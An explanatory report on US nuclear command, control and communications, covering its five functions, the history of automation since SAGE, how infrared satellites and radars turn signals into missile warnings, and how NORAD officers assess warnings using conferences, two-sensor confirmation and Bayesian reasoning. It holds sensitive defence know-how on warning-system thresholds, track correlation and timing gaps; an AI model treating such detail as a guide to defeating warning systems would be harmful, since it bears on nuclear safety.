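# Which nuclear command functions are automated today and where humans are deliberately retained

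## What does a nuclear command system do, and what does it mean to automate part of it?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures, facilities and equipment through which a country's leaders direct its nuclear forces. American NC3 runs from the infrared satellites and radars that watch for missile launches, through command posts in the Pentagon, in Nebraska and aboard aircraft, to the receivers of missile crews, bombers and submarines. Nobody designed it as a whole. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Larsen, 2019) describes how the Air Force and the Navy started in the 1950s with incompatible equipment that could reach only their own forces, and how the Air Force kept adding a system whenever it found a new requirement. It puts the total at as many as 160 systems, depending on who counts. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications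 (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components.

Davis (2020) acknowledges that the terminology is confusing and distinguishes three terms. "Nuclear command and control" (NC2) is the President's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 is the apparatus that makes this possible. The "Nuclear Command and Control System" is broader and also includes weapon safety, weapon security and the response to accidents.

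### Always and never

The aim of a nuclear command system is to satisfy what specialists call the always/never rule. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon "must always detonate on an intended target when authorized by the President" and must never detonate otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, uses the usual terms for these two requirements: positive control ensures that the weapons can be used exactly as ordered, and negative control ensures that nobody can use them without the President's explicit authorization.

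A nuclear command system must prevent unauthorized or mistaken launches and also ensure that a real order is carried out, and these goals conflict. A lock on a weapon guards against a rogue crew, but it is also one more part that can jam when a real order comes. Letting more officers give the order would protect against the death of the President in a surprise attack, but it would also increase the number of people who could start a war by mistake. Much of the argument over automation is about which goal a given machine serves.

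The US Department of Defense limits the probability that a nuclear warhead detonates prematurely. In normal conditions, the chance of this happening before the enabling and arming signals arrive may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the enabling signals arrive. Designers meet these limits partly by requiring human input. One of the electrical gates inside a modern US warhead opens only on a signal of human intent, which a person must enter and the weapon may not store. These limits apply to the hardware and don't cover the chance that a President acts on a false warning.

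### Five functions, and the path from sensor to launch

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2016* (2016) divides the work of nuclear command into five functions and defines each one. The 2020 revision repeats the list. The department's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear policy, also lists five "essential functions", but words them differently. The table sets the two lists side by side, though the matching is approximate because neither document refers to the other's wording.

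| Handbook function | What it covers | Nearest wording in the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting, assessing and passing on information about friendly and enemy forces, possible targets and world events | Detection, warning and attack characterization |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for the use of nuclear weapons | Adaptive nuclear planning |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation when leaders consider using or moving the weapons | Decision-making conferencing |
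| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Receiving and executing presidential orders |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the forces | Enabling the management and direction of forces |

The handbook's "situation monitoring" is broader than the 2022 phrase, which is about detecting an attack. It includes news broadcasts and weather forecasts as well as warning sensors. The 2022 wording also adds "adaptive", which Larsen explains as working out responses during a crisis rather than only choosing among existing plans. He summarizes the whole list as understanding the situation, deciding what to do, and doing it.

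In a crisis these functions become a sequence. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the revised 2020 handbook, names the steps up to the assessment of an attack and traces the path of the order after it. Simplified, the chain for a missile attack on North America runs as follows:

1. Satellites and radars detect an event and report it (surveillance).
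2. Processing centres combine the reports with each other and with intelligence (correlation).
3. Operators study automated displays of the event and confirm it by voice with the sensor sites (warning).
4. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, judges whether an attack is really in progress (assessment).
5. An emergency conference carries that judgment to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and advisers brief the President on the options.
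6. The President authorizes nuclear use, or does not.
7. A command post sends the forces an emergency action message, the short coded message that carries the order.
8. Crews authenticate the message, which means checking that it is what it claims to be and has no bearing on whether the order is wise.
9. Crews carry out the launch, and the missile's own equipment takes over.

Planning and force management are not on this list because they go on every day, whether or not there is a crisis. However, the options in step 5 come largely from earlier planning, and step 9 depends on years of maintenance and training.

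### What counts as automation

Each of the five functions relies on both people and machines. Even decision-making, as the US Department of Defense defines it, depends on "decision-support tools" and fast connections. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a function are automated than whether the whole function is.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" fits nuclear warning badly, because satellites took on jobs that no human had ever done. Here, a step counts as automated if a machine performs it and a person could, whether or not anyone ever did.

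The standard way of dividing such steps comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system can be almost entirely automatic at one stage and entirely manual at the next.

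In the nuclear chain, satellites and radars acquire information. Analysis covers correlation and much of what appears on the warning displays. Decision selection happens at least twice, when the NORAD commander judges the warning and when the President chooses a response. Carrying out the decision includes sending the message, the crew's actions and everything the missile does afterwards. One stage can also contain others, as when a crew receives an order, analyses it to check that it is authentic, and acts, all within what looks from Washington like a single execution step.

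Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so counting jobs can miss its effects. An operator who once read raw radar returns and now reads a computer's summary of them would appear unchanged on an organisation chart, but the job is now to check a conclusion that somebody else's software has already reached.

### SAGE

Automation has been part of nuclear command from the start. In September 1949 a US Air Force plane landed in Alaska with filter papers full of radioactive debris that could only have come from an atomic explosion. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, the laboratory was founded for the air defence project that followed, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE). Its designers, George Valley and Jay Forrester, proposed a net of radars and other data sources feeding digital computers in a 1953 memo quoted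 in Tom's Hardware's *Computer History*. IBM, which built the computers, calls SAGE the world's largest computer project of its time.

SAGE, an air-defence network built to stop Soviet bombers, went into service in 1958, a year after the United States and Canada finished the Distant Early Warning radars across the Arctic and set up NORAD. Before the late 1950s, Larsen writes, the plan for ordering nuclear bombers into action had relied on commercial telephone lines and long-range radio. Hays counts SAGE among the earliest systems that contributed to NC3, although it had no part in ordering a retaliatory strike.

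SAGE divided the work between people and machines. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the system linked 23 sites and processed radar data, weather reports and other information. Operators sat at consoles that displayed the aircraft in their sector, asked for details of an object, and used a light gun, a pointing device held against the screen, to assign it an identification number. An article republished by Pocket describes the interception. Data from ground controllers steered the interceptor automatically towards the bomber while the pilot adjusted only the throttle. Once the target came within range of the fighter's own radar, the pilot took over, chose a weapon and fired. The autopilot then flew the plane home.

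Of the four stages, SAGE heavily automated acquisition, analysis and, more surprisingly, execution. People still identified aircraft and shot at them, so "semi-automatic" was an accurate name. By the time the network was fully operational in 1963, the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles, which left people much less time to respond.

### Written rules, learned rules, and what happens when nobody acts

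SAGE ran on fixed rules that programmers wrote for each kind of input. Most of what people now call AI uses machine learning, in which engineers derive the rules by fitting software to data. Suppose a warning computer has to distinguish a missile's exhaust from a forest fire. An engineer using fixed rules would specify how bright a source must be, how long it must burn and how it must move to count as a missile. With machine learning, the engineer would instead supply many labelled examples of both, and the fitting process would produce a rule for separating them.

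Fixed rules and learned software fail in different ways. An inspector can read a fixed rule and find the line that went wrong, but the rule covers only what its writers foresaw. Learned software can pick up patterns that nobody knows how to state, but it may go wrong without notice on inputs unlike its training examples. No country has ever undergone a massed nuclear missile attack, so a learned detector would have to train on test firings, space launches and simulations, with no real examples of the case that matters most. Both kinds of software count as automation, so calling a function "automated" doesn't specify which risk is present.

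Automated systems also differ in what they require of the human overseeing them. In one arrangement, a step cannot go forward until a person acts. This is the strict sense of "human in the loop", a phrase that US commanders also use in their public promises. In the other, the machine goes ahead unless a person stops it, so the human has only a veto. The two can look identical when nothing is happening, with the same officer watching the same screen.

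If an officer does nothing because the line is dead, only ninety seconds remain, or the officer is confused or has been killed, the outcome depends on whether a launch requires the officer to act or the officer can only veto it. Inaction prevents a launch in the first case and allows it in the second. The requirement to act therefore errs on the side of "never", and the veto on the side of "always". A government's claim that humans remain in control, or that a person "oversees" some step, is incomplete unless it specifies which arrangement applies.

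### How anyone outside knows

Public knowledge of nuclear command systems rests on evidence of uneven quality. Some comes from official handbooks, policy reviews and military instructions. Some comes from formerly restricted records, such as a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual of nuclear operations doctrine that became public through the declassification efforts of a private researcher, John Greenewald. Former insiders have also published accounts. In the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, former Pentagon official John Harvey gives his own list of four functions: detecting an attack, convening the President's conference, communicating the decision, and keeping control of the surviving forces. The rest is analysts' inference, some of it very good.

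Official public documents on nuclear command are not necessarily binding, and some draw on secret ones. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters 2020 Handbook* (2020) describes itself as "neither authoritative nor directive" and refers readers to statutes and directives for definitive guidance. The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) took the five functions from a Joint Chiefs document marked Secret, and it lists the system's technical performance criteria under the same marking. The Biden administration sent Congress a classified nuclear posture review in March 2022 and released the public version only that October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. Outsiders can therefore learn with fair confidence what the functions are and who performs them, but it is much harder to establish how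 quickly and reliably the machines must perform and how the software reaches its results.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007), which was cleared for public release, requires that improvements to the system ensure that "no action other than presidential-intended action will be taken". This is a clear statement of negative control, but the charter leaves the technical standards for meeting it to other documents.

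Even careful secondary accounts need checking. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4B command aircraft is always in the air. The US Department of Defense claims only that one is always ready to take off within minutes. This difference matters considerably when judging whether command would survive a surprise attack.

The United States also releases far more evidence than other nuclear states. American officials testify to Congress, federal auditors publish reports on the system's faults, and researchers can request old records. Even so, the American evidence is uneven. Larsen finds the Navy "considerably more tight-lipped" than the Air Force, so the missile silos are easier to document than the submarines, and much of the older literature that Davis points to dates from the Cold War. American practice is a poor guide to what Russia or China has automated, so where documents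 from those countries are missing, the answer is often unknown.

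## How do machines turn sensor signals into a missile warning?

In American missile warning, computers do almost all the work between the sensor and the operator's screen. Official fact sheets list the results, such as a missile's type and predicted impact point, but not the calculations. Patents and engineering papers supply much of this missing detail by showing how engineers have designed or simulated such software, but they don't show which version runs today.

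### From a bright spot to a launch point

A rising missile gives off intense infrared radiation until its engine burns out. The United States has watched for this radiation from orbit since the early 1970s, first with the Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites and later also with their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). *Launch Detection Satellite System Engineering Error Analysis* (Beaulieu, Alfriend and Jerardi, 1998) explains that the whole DSP satellite spins six times a minute to sweep more than 6,000 detector cells across the Earth. A cell that passes over an infrared source produces a voltage proportional to the source's brightness. The cell's position and the satellite's angle of rotation at that instant give the source's direction. The satellite therefore records a time, brightness and direction for each source every ten seconds, but not its distance.

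Many bright spots come from sunlight reflecting off clouds, forest fires or protons striking the detectors, rather than from missiles. *Background adaptive target detection and tracking with multiple observation and processing stages* (Pfeiffer, Tsai and colleagues, 1999), a Raytheon patent from Air Force-funded work on a later kind of satellite, describes a way to remove these false signals. The software first deletes isolated spikes, the usual trace of a proton. It then estimates each detector's background from its recent readings and subtracts it. It averages a short stretch of readings over broken cloud, where the background changes quickly, and a longer stretch when the scene is uniform. It finds the right length by repeated small corrections, much as machine-learning software does in training, but engineers wrote nearly everything else in the design as fixed rules.

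Subtraction leaves noise and possibly a target. The software measures how much this remaining signal fluctuates and sets a threshold at some multiple of that fluctuation. If the noise follows a bell curve, it will exceed a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations once in a million readings. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), which evaluates a proposed surveillance constellation, adopts that one-in-a-million rate. It calculates that, for a satellite in geostationary orbit, the plume of an intercontinental missile would be about 780,000 times stronger than the sensor noise, while an SR-71 reconnaissance jet would be only about eight times stronger. Random sensor noise is therefore a minor problem in detecting large missiles compared with other hot or bright objects.

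In the design by Pfeiffer and colleagues, the software also counts the detections it has classed as noise and raises or lowers the threshold until the count reaches a preset value. This keeps false detections from overwhelming the later stages, but makes the sensor less sensitive wherever the background is worst.

The software tests the shape and motion of detections that pass the threshold. In a simulation of one difficult scene, a shape test removed half of the false peaks and lost fewer than one in a hundred of the faintest targets. The software normally treats a source that stays at one point on the Earth's surface as clutter. But a missile that has just launched has hardly moved, so the software also checks how the brightness of newly found stationary sources changes over several scans. A moving source must appear in three of four consecutive scans, including the latest two, at positions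 that fit a straight line.

The software then compares the track with known missiles. For each type, a database holds a profile of how brightness, height and distance travelled change with time after launch, and the software picks the best match. Beaulieu and colleagues call this selection complex and assume in their analysis that the software has chosen correctly. Under the Raytheon design, the software treats a track as spurious if it does not reasonably match any known type. This rule removes many false tracks, but it could also remove a real missile whose behaviour is not in the database.

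With the type settled, the software can estimate where the missile came from. Beaulieu and colleagues modelled the method that a warning system for short-range missiles, TALON SHIELD/ALERT, used with DSP data:

1. The software extends the line of sight of each satellite's first detection down to the Earth's surface and averages the resulting points. This gives a rough launch point.
2. It sets the launch time at 20 seconds before the first detection, because cloud and the gaps between scans usually hide the lift-off.
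3. It does the same averaging for the last detections and takes the heading from the line between the two points.
4. It calculates the directions that the satellites should have measured if this guess were right, and compares them with the directions they did measure.
5. It adjusts six quantities (launch time, latitude, longitude, height, heading and how steeply the missile climbs) to shrink the squared differences, and repeats until the changes become negligible.

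The engine can stop between two scans, so the software estimates burnout as the midpoint between the last detection and whichever comes first: the next scan that would have detected the plume, or the latest burnout time the profile allows. The missile's position and speed at burnout determine the rest of its flight. In simulations of a missile with a 300-kilometre range tracked by three satellites, the region of uncertainty averaged about 0.1 square kilometres around the launch point and was always at least about 3 square kilometres around the impact point. Small errors in where the telescope was pointing reduced accuracy the most. Shortening the scan from 10 seconds to 2.5 cut the launch-point region to about a quarter of its size. All these figures assume that the missile flies exactly as its profile predicts, which real missiles do not.

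For long-range missiles the impact estimate is much rougher, because the satellites do not measure distance to the missile. In a Chinese simulation, *Impact-point precision analysis of DSP ballistic missile early warning system*, Pan and Liu (2015) found that two satellites could predict the impact point to within 10 to 50 kilometres, which is enough to identify the region under attack but not a particular silo. *Ballistic missile track initiation from satellite observations* (Yeddanapudi, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 1994) calls starting a track from satellite data a "very ill-conditioned" problem, meaning that small errors in the measurements produce large errors in the result.

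### From a radar echo to an impact point

A radar measures distance directly, but a ground-based radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The satellite track can be used to direct the radar's search. *Trajectory and launch point estimation for ballistic missiles* describes the calculation for short-range missiles. The software projects the track and its uncertainty forward to the time when the radar can first detect the missile, which gives a region of sky to search.

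American missile-warning radars have used computer tracking from the start. According to Stone and Banner's *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites and Planets*, engineers built a test radar at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts to demonstrate the computerized tracking that the first network, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, would need. The network's modern successors have fixed antennas. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, electronics redirect the beam in millionths of a second, so a radar can alternate pulses between tracking known objects and searching for new ones. Raytheon, the manufacturer, says in *The Early Warning Radar stands guard* (2022) that the radar can track more than 1,000 objects at once.

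Radar software divides the search volume into cells by direction and distance, and compares the echo from each cell with a threshold. If a radar checks a million cells in each scan, and noise crosses the threshold in any given cell once in a million scans, the radar will average one false detection per scan (1,000,000 × 0.000001), so announcing every detection would make it useless.

The software therefore starts a track only after repeated detections. If it requires three detections in the same cell within five scans, there are ten ways to choose the three scans, and the probability of noise causing detections in all three is about (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. The probability for one cell is about 10⁻¹⁷. Across a million cells, the expected number of false tracks is 10⁻¹¹ per five-scan window. If a scan takes ten seconds, noise alone would create a false track about once in 160,000 years.

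A missile moves from cell to cell, so a practical rule has to be looser. If the second detection may fall in any of 100 nearby cells and the third in any of 10 cells along the projected path, the expected number of false tracks grows a thousandfold, but that is still only one in about 160 years.

Both figures, however, depend on multiplying the three probabilities together, which is valid only if a false detection in one scan doesn't make another more likely in the next. Random noise inside a receiver nearly meets this condition. A satellite crossing the beam does not, because it returns an echo scan after scan. Neither does a faulty component that inserts the same error every time, as happened in some of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. Suppose one new false detection in a thousand comes from a persistent source. Five new detections arrive in each window, so a persistent one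 arrives about once in 200 windows, and it will pass the test. The interval between false tracks then drops from 160,000 years to less than three hours. Requiring four detections instead of three would hardly help, since the same source will produce the fourth as well.

Once a track exists, the software has to combine each new measurement with the earlier ones. A standard tool for this is the Kalman filter, a variant of which Pan and Liu used in their simulation. It works in two alternating steps. It predicts where the object should be now from the previous estimate and the laws of motion, and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

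*new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)*

The gain, K, depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. In the simplest case, it is the squared error of the prediction divided by the sum of both squared errors. Suppose the filter predicts an altitude of 400 kilometres with a typical error of 3, and the radar measures 406 with a typical error of 1. K is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9, and the new estimate is 405.4 kilometres. Its typical error is about 0.95 kilometres, slightly less than the radar measurement's. A working filter does this for position and velocity in three dimensions at once. The official radar fact sheets do not name the filter the radars use.

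After burnout a ballistic missile coasts, so the software can project its path to the ground and calculate the impact point and time of arrival. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, an error of one metre per second in the estimated speed at burnout moves the computed impact point by about six kilometres, but continued tracking reduces the error.

The calculation also assumes that the object keeps coasting. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) examines weapons that an attacker sends into orbit on an ordinary space launcher, along a path that earlier satellites have used. American satellites would detect the launch, but if the warning system mistook it for a satellite launch, the earliest sign of attack would be the firing of the rocket that brings the weapon down. Until that rocket fires, the system has no impact point to compute, because the weapon's orbit does not meet the ground.

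### Matching tracks and counting objects

Three satellites watching ten missiles can produce thirty tracks. Track correlation, the computation that groups detections of the same object, should reduce these to ten. The display shows thirteen missiles if the computation fails to match three of the tracks with the others, or nine if it merges two missiles that fly close together.

IBM's patent *Method and system for N-track correlation* describes one procedure for infrared satellites. The software keeps a set of established tracks and builds short partial tracks from new detections. It then tries to attach each partial track to an established one, starting with the clearest evidence. It attaches a partial track that shares at least three detections with an established track over at least four common scans, or two detections if they have only two or three scans in common. For the rest, it first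 compares partial and established tracks with detections from the same satellite and scores how well they fit together. It then compares tracks from different satellites, checking whether their lines of sight are consistent with one object moving through space. Partial tracks that still match nothing become new established tracks, which in effect adds objects to the count.

Two rules in the patent prevent double counting. The software may assign each detection to only one established track, and it never moves a partial track after attaching it. The second rule keeps the computation manageable, but it also makes early mistakes permanent. A partial track attached to the wrong neighbour can pull the projected path away from the missile's real one, or end the track.

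Software must convert tracks with different kinds of data to a common form before comparing them. A radar track has a position and velocity, while a single satellite supplies only a series of directions. In general, the software projects both tracks to the same moment and checks whether the gap between them is small relative to their combined uncertainty. A large uncertainty makes it easy to match tracks from different missiles by mistake, and underestimating the uncertainty makes the software count one missile as two.

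The number of missiles also differs from the number of warheads. Infrared satellites count burning boosters, but one booster may later release several warheads as well as decoys, and its empty stages keep flying beside them. Radars can separate these objects but must still classify each one. The Missile Defense Agency's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars, AN/FPS-132* (2013) lists classifying re-entry vehicles and other space objects among the radars' tasks. The agency plans new classification software for them, Advanced Object Classification 1.1, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. plans strategic radar upgrade to strengthen missile defences*.

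### The message and the crew that releases it

The end product is a standard report that gives the missile's type, the place and time of launch, the heading and the predicted impact point, according to *Space Based Infrared System*, a 2011 brochure from Lockheed Martin, which built SBIRS. Software at the Mission Control Station combines data from several satellites into a single report for each event. Military operators then review the report and release it to users around the world.

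The older DSP system divided the work in a similar way. *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), from the Air Force teaching text *AU Space Primer*, explains that the ground station produced event messages "either automatically or via operator intervention". A crew in the operations centre then evaluated and released all the data. On this description, the crew was strictly in the loop, because even an automatically produced message was not sent until they released it. These accounts are old, and newer software may handle release differently.

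The U.S. Space Force calls the operation of the radars "semi-automatic". Computers distinguish between types of vehicle, calculate launch and impact points, and send the results to Colorado Springs. The staff monitor and maintain the equipment, set priorities and schedules, and serve as "a final check of the validity of warnings" before commanders assess them.

Crews have plenty of practice with real infrared events. *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 of them in 2014, about 22 a day. Hardly any of this practice resembles a large nuclear attack, in which many reports would arrive within minutes.

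*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a more automatic arrangement, in which the system generates an alert by itself when sensor data exceed preset thresholds, but in the United States only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The automatic alert fits the official accounts of automatic message writing. The two-sensor requirement is hard to reconcile with them, because the satellite ground stations write launch reports from infrared data alone, often before any radar could detect the missile. The requirement makes more sense as a condition for high confidence in an attack than for the first report. The official fact sheets give no threshold values, so outsiders cannot calculate the expected rate of false alerts.

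Processing happens in orbit and on the ground. According to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS)* (February 2023), SBIRS sensors pick out events on board and send them down with the raw data, so ground software can examine the original scene without relying on the satellite's selection. One primary and one backup ground station handle both SBIRS and the remaining DSP satellites. An Air National Guard unit runs a mobile system that processes DSP data and could continue if the fixed stations were lost.

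In 2020 the Space Force hired Raytheon to build a replacement for the ground software, called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Air & Space Forces Magazine describes FORGE as serving both SBIRS and the next generation of infrared satellites. Shephard's *Raytheon missile warning data processing system declared operational* reported in May 2024 that FORGE's data-processing framework had reached operational status for SBIRS. This does not mean that operators have retired the earlier software, so the two may still be running side by side in 2026.

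## Why do people judge whether a warning is real?

A launch report gives NORAD a missile's type, origin and predicted impact point, but it doesn't establish that the United States is under attack. The report may be wrong, or the missile may be a test, a satellite launcher or a conventional weapon. NORAD's commander has to judge whether the attack is real, a step called warning assessment.

No adjustment to the sensors would remove the need for people to judge whether a warning is real. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces. (Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute is not the Peter Hays who wrote the Federation of American Scientists study.) According to the instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, operators can reduce the rate of anomalous reports by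 making the sensors less sensitive, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

The best balance between speed and accuracy depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Troops overseas may have only minutes to take cover from a short-range missile, so their commanders have chosen to get reports as fast as possible, accepting that more will be false. For an attack on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes considers it misleading, perhaps delusional, to plan on having unambiguous information, because real information is normally degraded.

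### What the crew checks

According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, when sensors detect a launch, NORAD's command director, the officer running the watch, first contacts the sensor sites. Meanwhile, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opens a conference call, and the director quickly tells everyone on it whether the launch threatens North America. If the data lines or NORAD's computers fail, the sensor crews report their detections by voice in a set format.

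The crew needs to know whether the sensors are working properly, because a radar that shows no missile is good evidence against an attack only if it is working and covers the right area. The 2011 instruction rates infrared and radar coverage separately: green if a system covers at least 75% of the threat area, yellow from 25% to just under 75%, and red below 25%. Moving or reconfiguring a sensor during maintenance can also produce strange readings.

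Crews also compare sources. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how four command posts received data on submarine-launched missiles both directly from the sensors and through NORAD's computers, so the three besides NORAD could each compare two separate calculations of the same attack. When a faulty chip produced false reports in June 1980, the direct feeds showed no launches, and the reported launches didn't follow the pattern of an attack.

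Some of the evidence comes from outside the warning system. Harvey's paper for the Nautilus Institute lists political developments, intelligence on whether an adversary has put its nuclear forces on alert, and corroboration from allies. This evidence matters partly because a missile's track does not show what it carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* stresses that missile warning is not the same as detecting a nuclear explosion, and points to American interest in long-range conventional strikes.

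NORAD's missile and space staff bring this material together and make a recommendation to the commander. It is less clear how the commander expresses his confidence. Hayes quotes a rule that officers must assess every nuclear detonation even if they have already "assessed as YES" earlier events, which suggests that the formal answer is a word rather than a percentage. Neither Hayes nor Hart and Goldwater describe a scale of confidence. Without an agreed scale, one officer's "yes" could mean 70% confidence and another's 99%.

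The assessment goes to the leaders of both the United States and Canada. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officer who judges whether an attack is under way should not also be responsible for responding to it, because both jobs would be done under extreme pressure and involve different considerations. Nobody they spoke to disagreed, although they admitted there had been little or no formal study of the question. The 2011 instruction weakens this separation in an emergency. If the responsible command cannot make an assessment, the task passes to the head of STRATCOM, who also commands the forces that would retaliate.

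### The conferences

An ambiguous or threatening report leads to a series of conferences with increasingly senior participants. Hart and Goldwater describe three types of conference and give figures for January 1979 through June 1980.

| Conference | Who takes part | Purpose | Number held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate the sensor data | 3,850, of which 147 concerned possible threats |
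| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Determine the nature of the threat and start protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | Bring in the national leadership if the threat persists | 0 |

By the first half of 1980, duty officers were holding about twelve missile display conferences a day. Most were routine, and the NORAD commander could end one by judging that the data showed no threat. At least some of the conference names have since changed. The 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences. Hayes found no comparable public figures for recent years.

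Protective measures begin before anyone is certain that a warning is real. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched several missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of an exercise. Early tracking data give only a fan-shaped area that a missile might reach, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a declassified memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, officers convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. The President's airborne command post began to taxi in the same minute, and Strategic Air Command, which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, had already changed its readiness. The conference ended five minutes later, after trackers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

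Commanders can move aircraft on weak evidence because the move is easy to reverse, but a missile launch is not, and there is little time to gather better evidence. Another article in War on the Rocks describes how planners divided the roughly 30 minutes available under "launch under attack", a posture the United States adopted in 1979 so that it could fire its land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them. They set aside at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left about 25 for detection, assessment and communication. Missiles from a nearby submarine would leave far less time. Neither Hart and Goldwater nor Hayes gives a deadline in minutes for the NORAD commander's judgment.

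### What the two-sensor requirement governs

American missile warning relies on dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics, infrared satellites and radars. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false satellite warning but doesn't produce the radar echo of a missile. Radars can also give false warnings. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes how a radar in Oregon misidentified an object falling from orbit as a submarine-launched missile in October 1979.

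Sources disagree about when the second sensor is necessary. Saltini and colleagues write that any American alert requires it, though they cite no source. Hays also describes dual phenomenology as a requirement, but he writes that satellite indications alone "might be sufficient to wake the President".

Official records show that the requirement for human judgment does not apply to the first alert. In Hart and Goldwater's account, satellites trigger the warning process, and duty officers then confer about what the satellites have detected. In the Oregon incident, a false report from one radar got as far as a threat assessment conference.

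Confirming an attack requires a second type of sensor. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a mandatory directive, states that the satellites' reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". It treats satellites and radars as separate systems that both help confirm an attack for national leaders. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment Ground-Based Radars* (2016) likewise says the radars' role is to independently confirm whether a launch detected by satellite is an inbound threat.

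Hays is therefore probably right that officers could contact the President on satellite evidence alone, while Saltini and colleagues apply to the first alert a standard meant for confirming an attack. None of these documents makes radar confirmation a legal condition for a presidential order. Dual phenomenology governs how much confidence can be placed in a warning, but a President could still act on less evidence.

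Waiting for confirmation takes much of the available time. Harvey estimates that the radars detect long-range missiles 10 to 20 minutes after launch. With a 30-minute flight and a five-minute launch sequence, this leaves 5 to 15 minutes to assess the radar data, hold the conference, decide and send the order. Confirmation also depends on old equipment. The Inspector General found that some radar sites had been operating since the 1960s, that their infrastructure was underfunded, and that staff were repairing or altering worn parts to keep the radars running.

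### How much one alarm proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a second sensor matters so much and why it cannot replace human judgment. The figures here are illustrative because the real ones are secret or unknown.

Suppose the prior, the probability of an attack before any alarm, is one in a million on an ordinary day. Suppose the sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, which would set off 99 alarms, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so a single alarm means about a 1% chance of attack, even though the sensor is right on 99.99% of days without one.

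The rule is easier to apply repeatedly in the form of odds:

*odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)*

The fraction here is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. One alarm raises odds of one in a million to about 0.01 to 1. A second alarm from an independent sensor with the same performance multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, to about 98 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

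That result depends on the sensors being independent. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that also sets off the other sensor, two alarms together mean only about a 49% chance of attack. Satellites and radar rely on different physics, so something in the outside world is unlikely to trigger false alarms in both. But their reports can still pass through the same computers, and computer faults caused false alarms in 1979 and 1980.

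If the same alarm comes during a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in a thousand, it raises that chance to about 91%. The sensor and its signal are unchanged, so the whole difference between 1% and 91% comes from the prior, the chance of an attack before the alarm. No sensor measures the prior, so people estimate it from their knowledge of the political situation and their beliefs about what the adversary wants.

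The absence of a second alarm is also evidence. If a radar that should detect 99% of attacks shows nothing, the 91% probability of an attack falls to about 9%. This holds only if the radar is healthy and the missiles should already have risen into its view.

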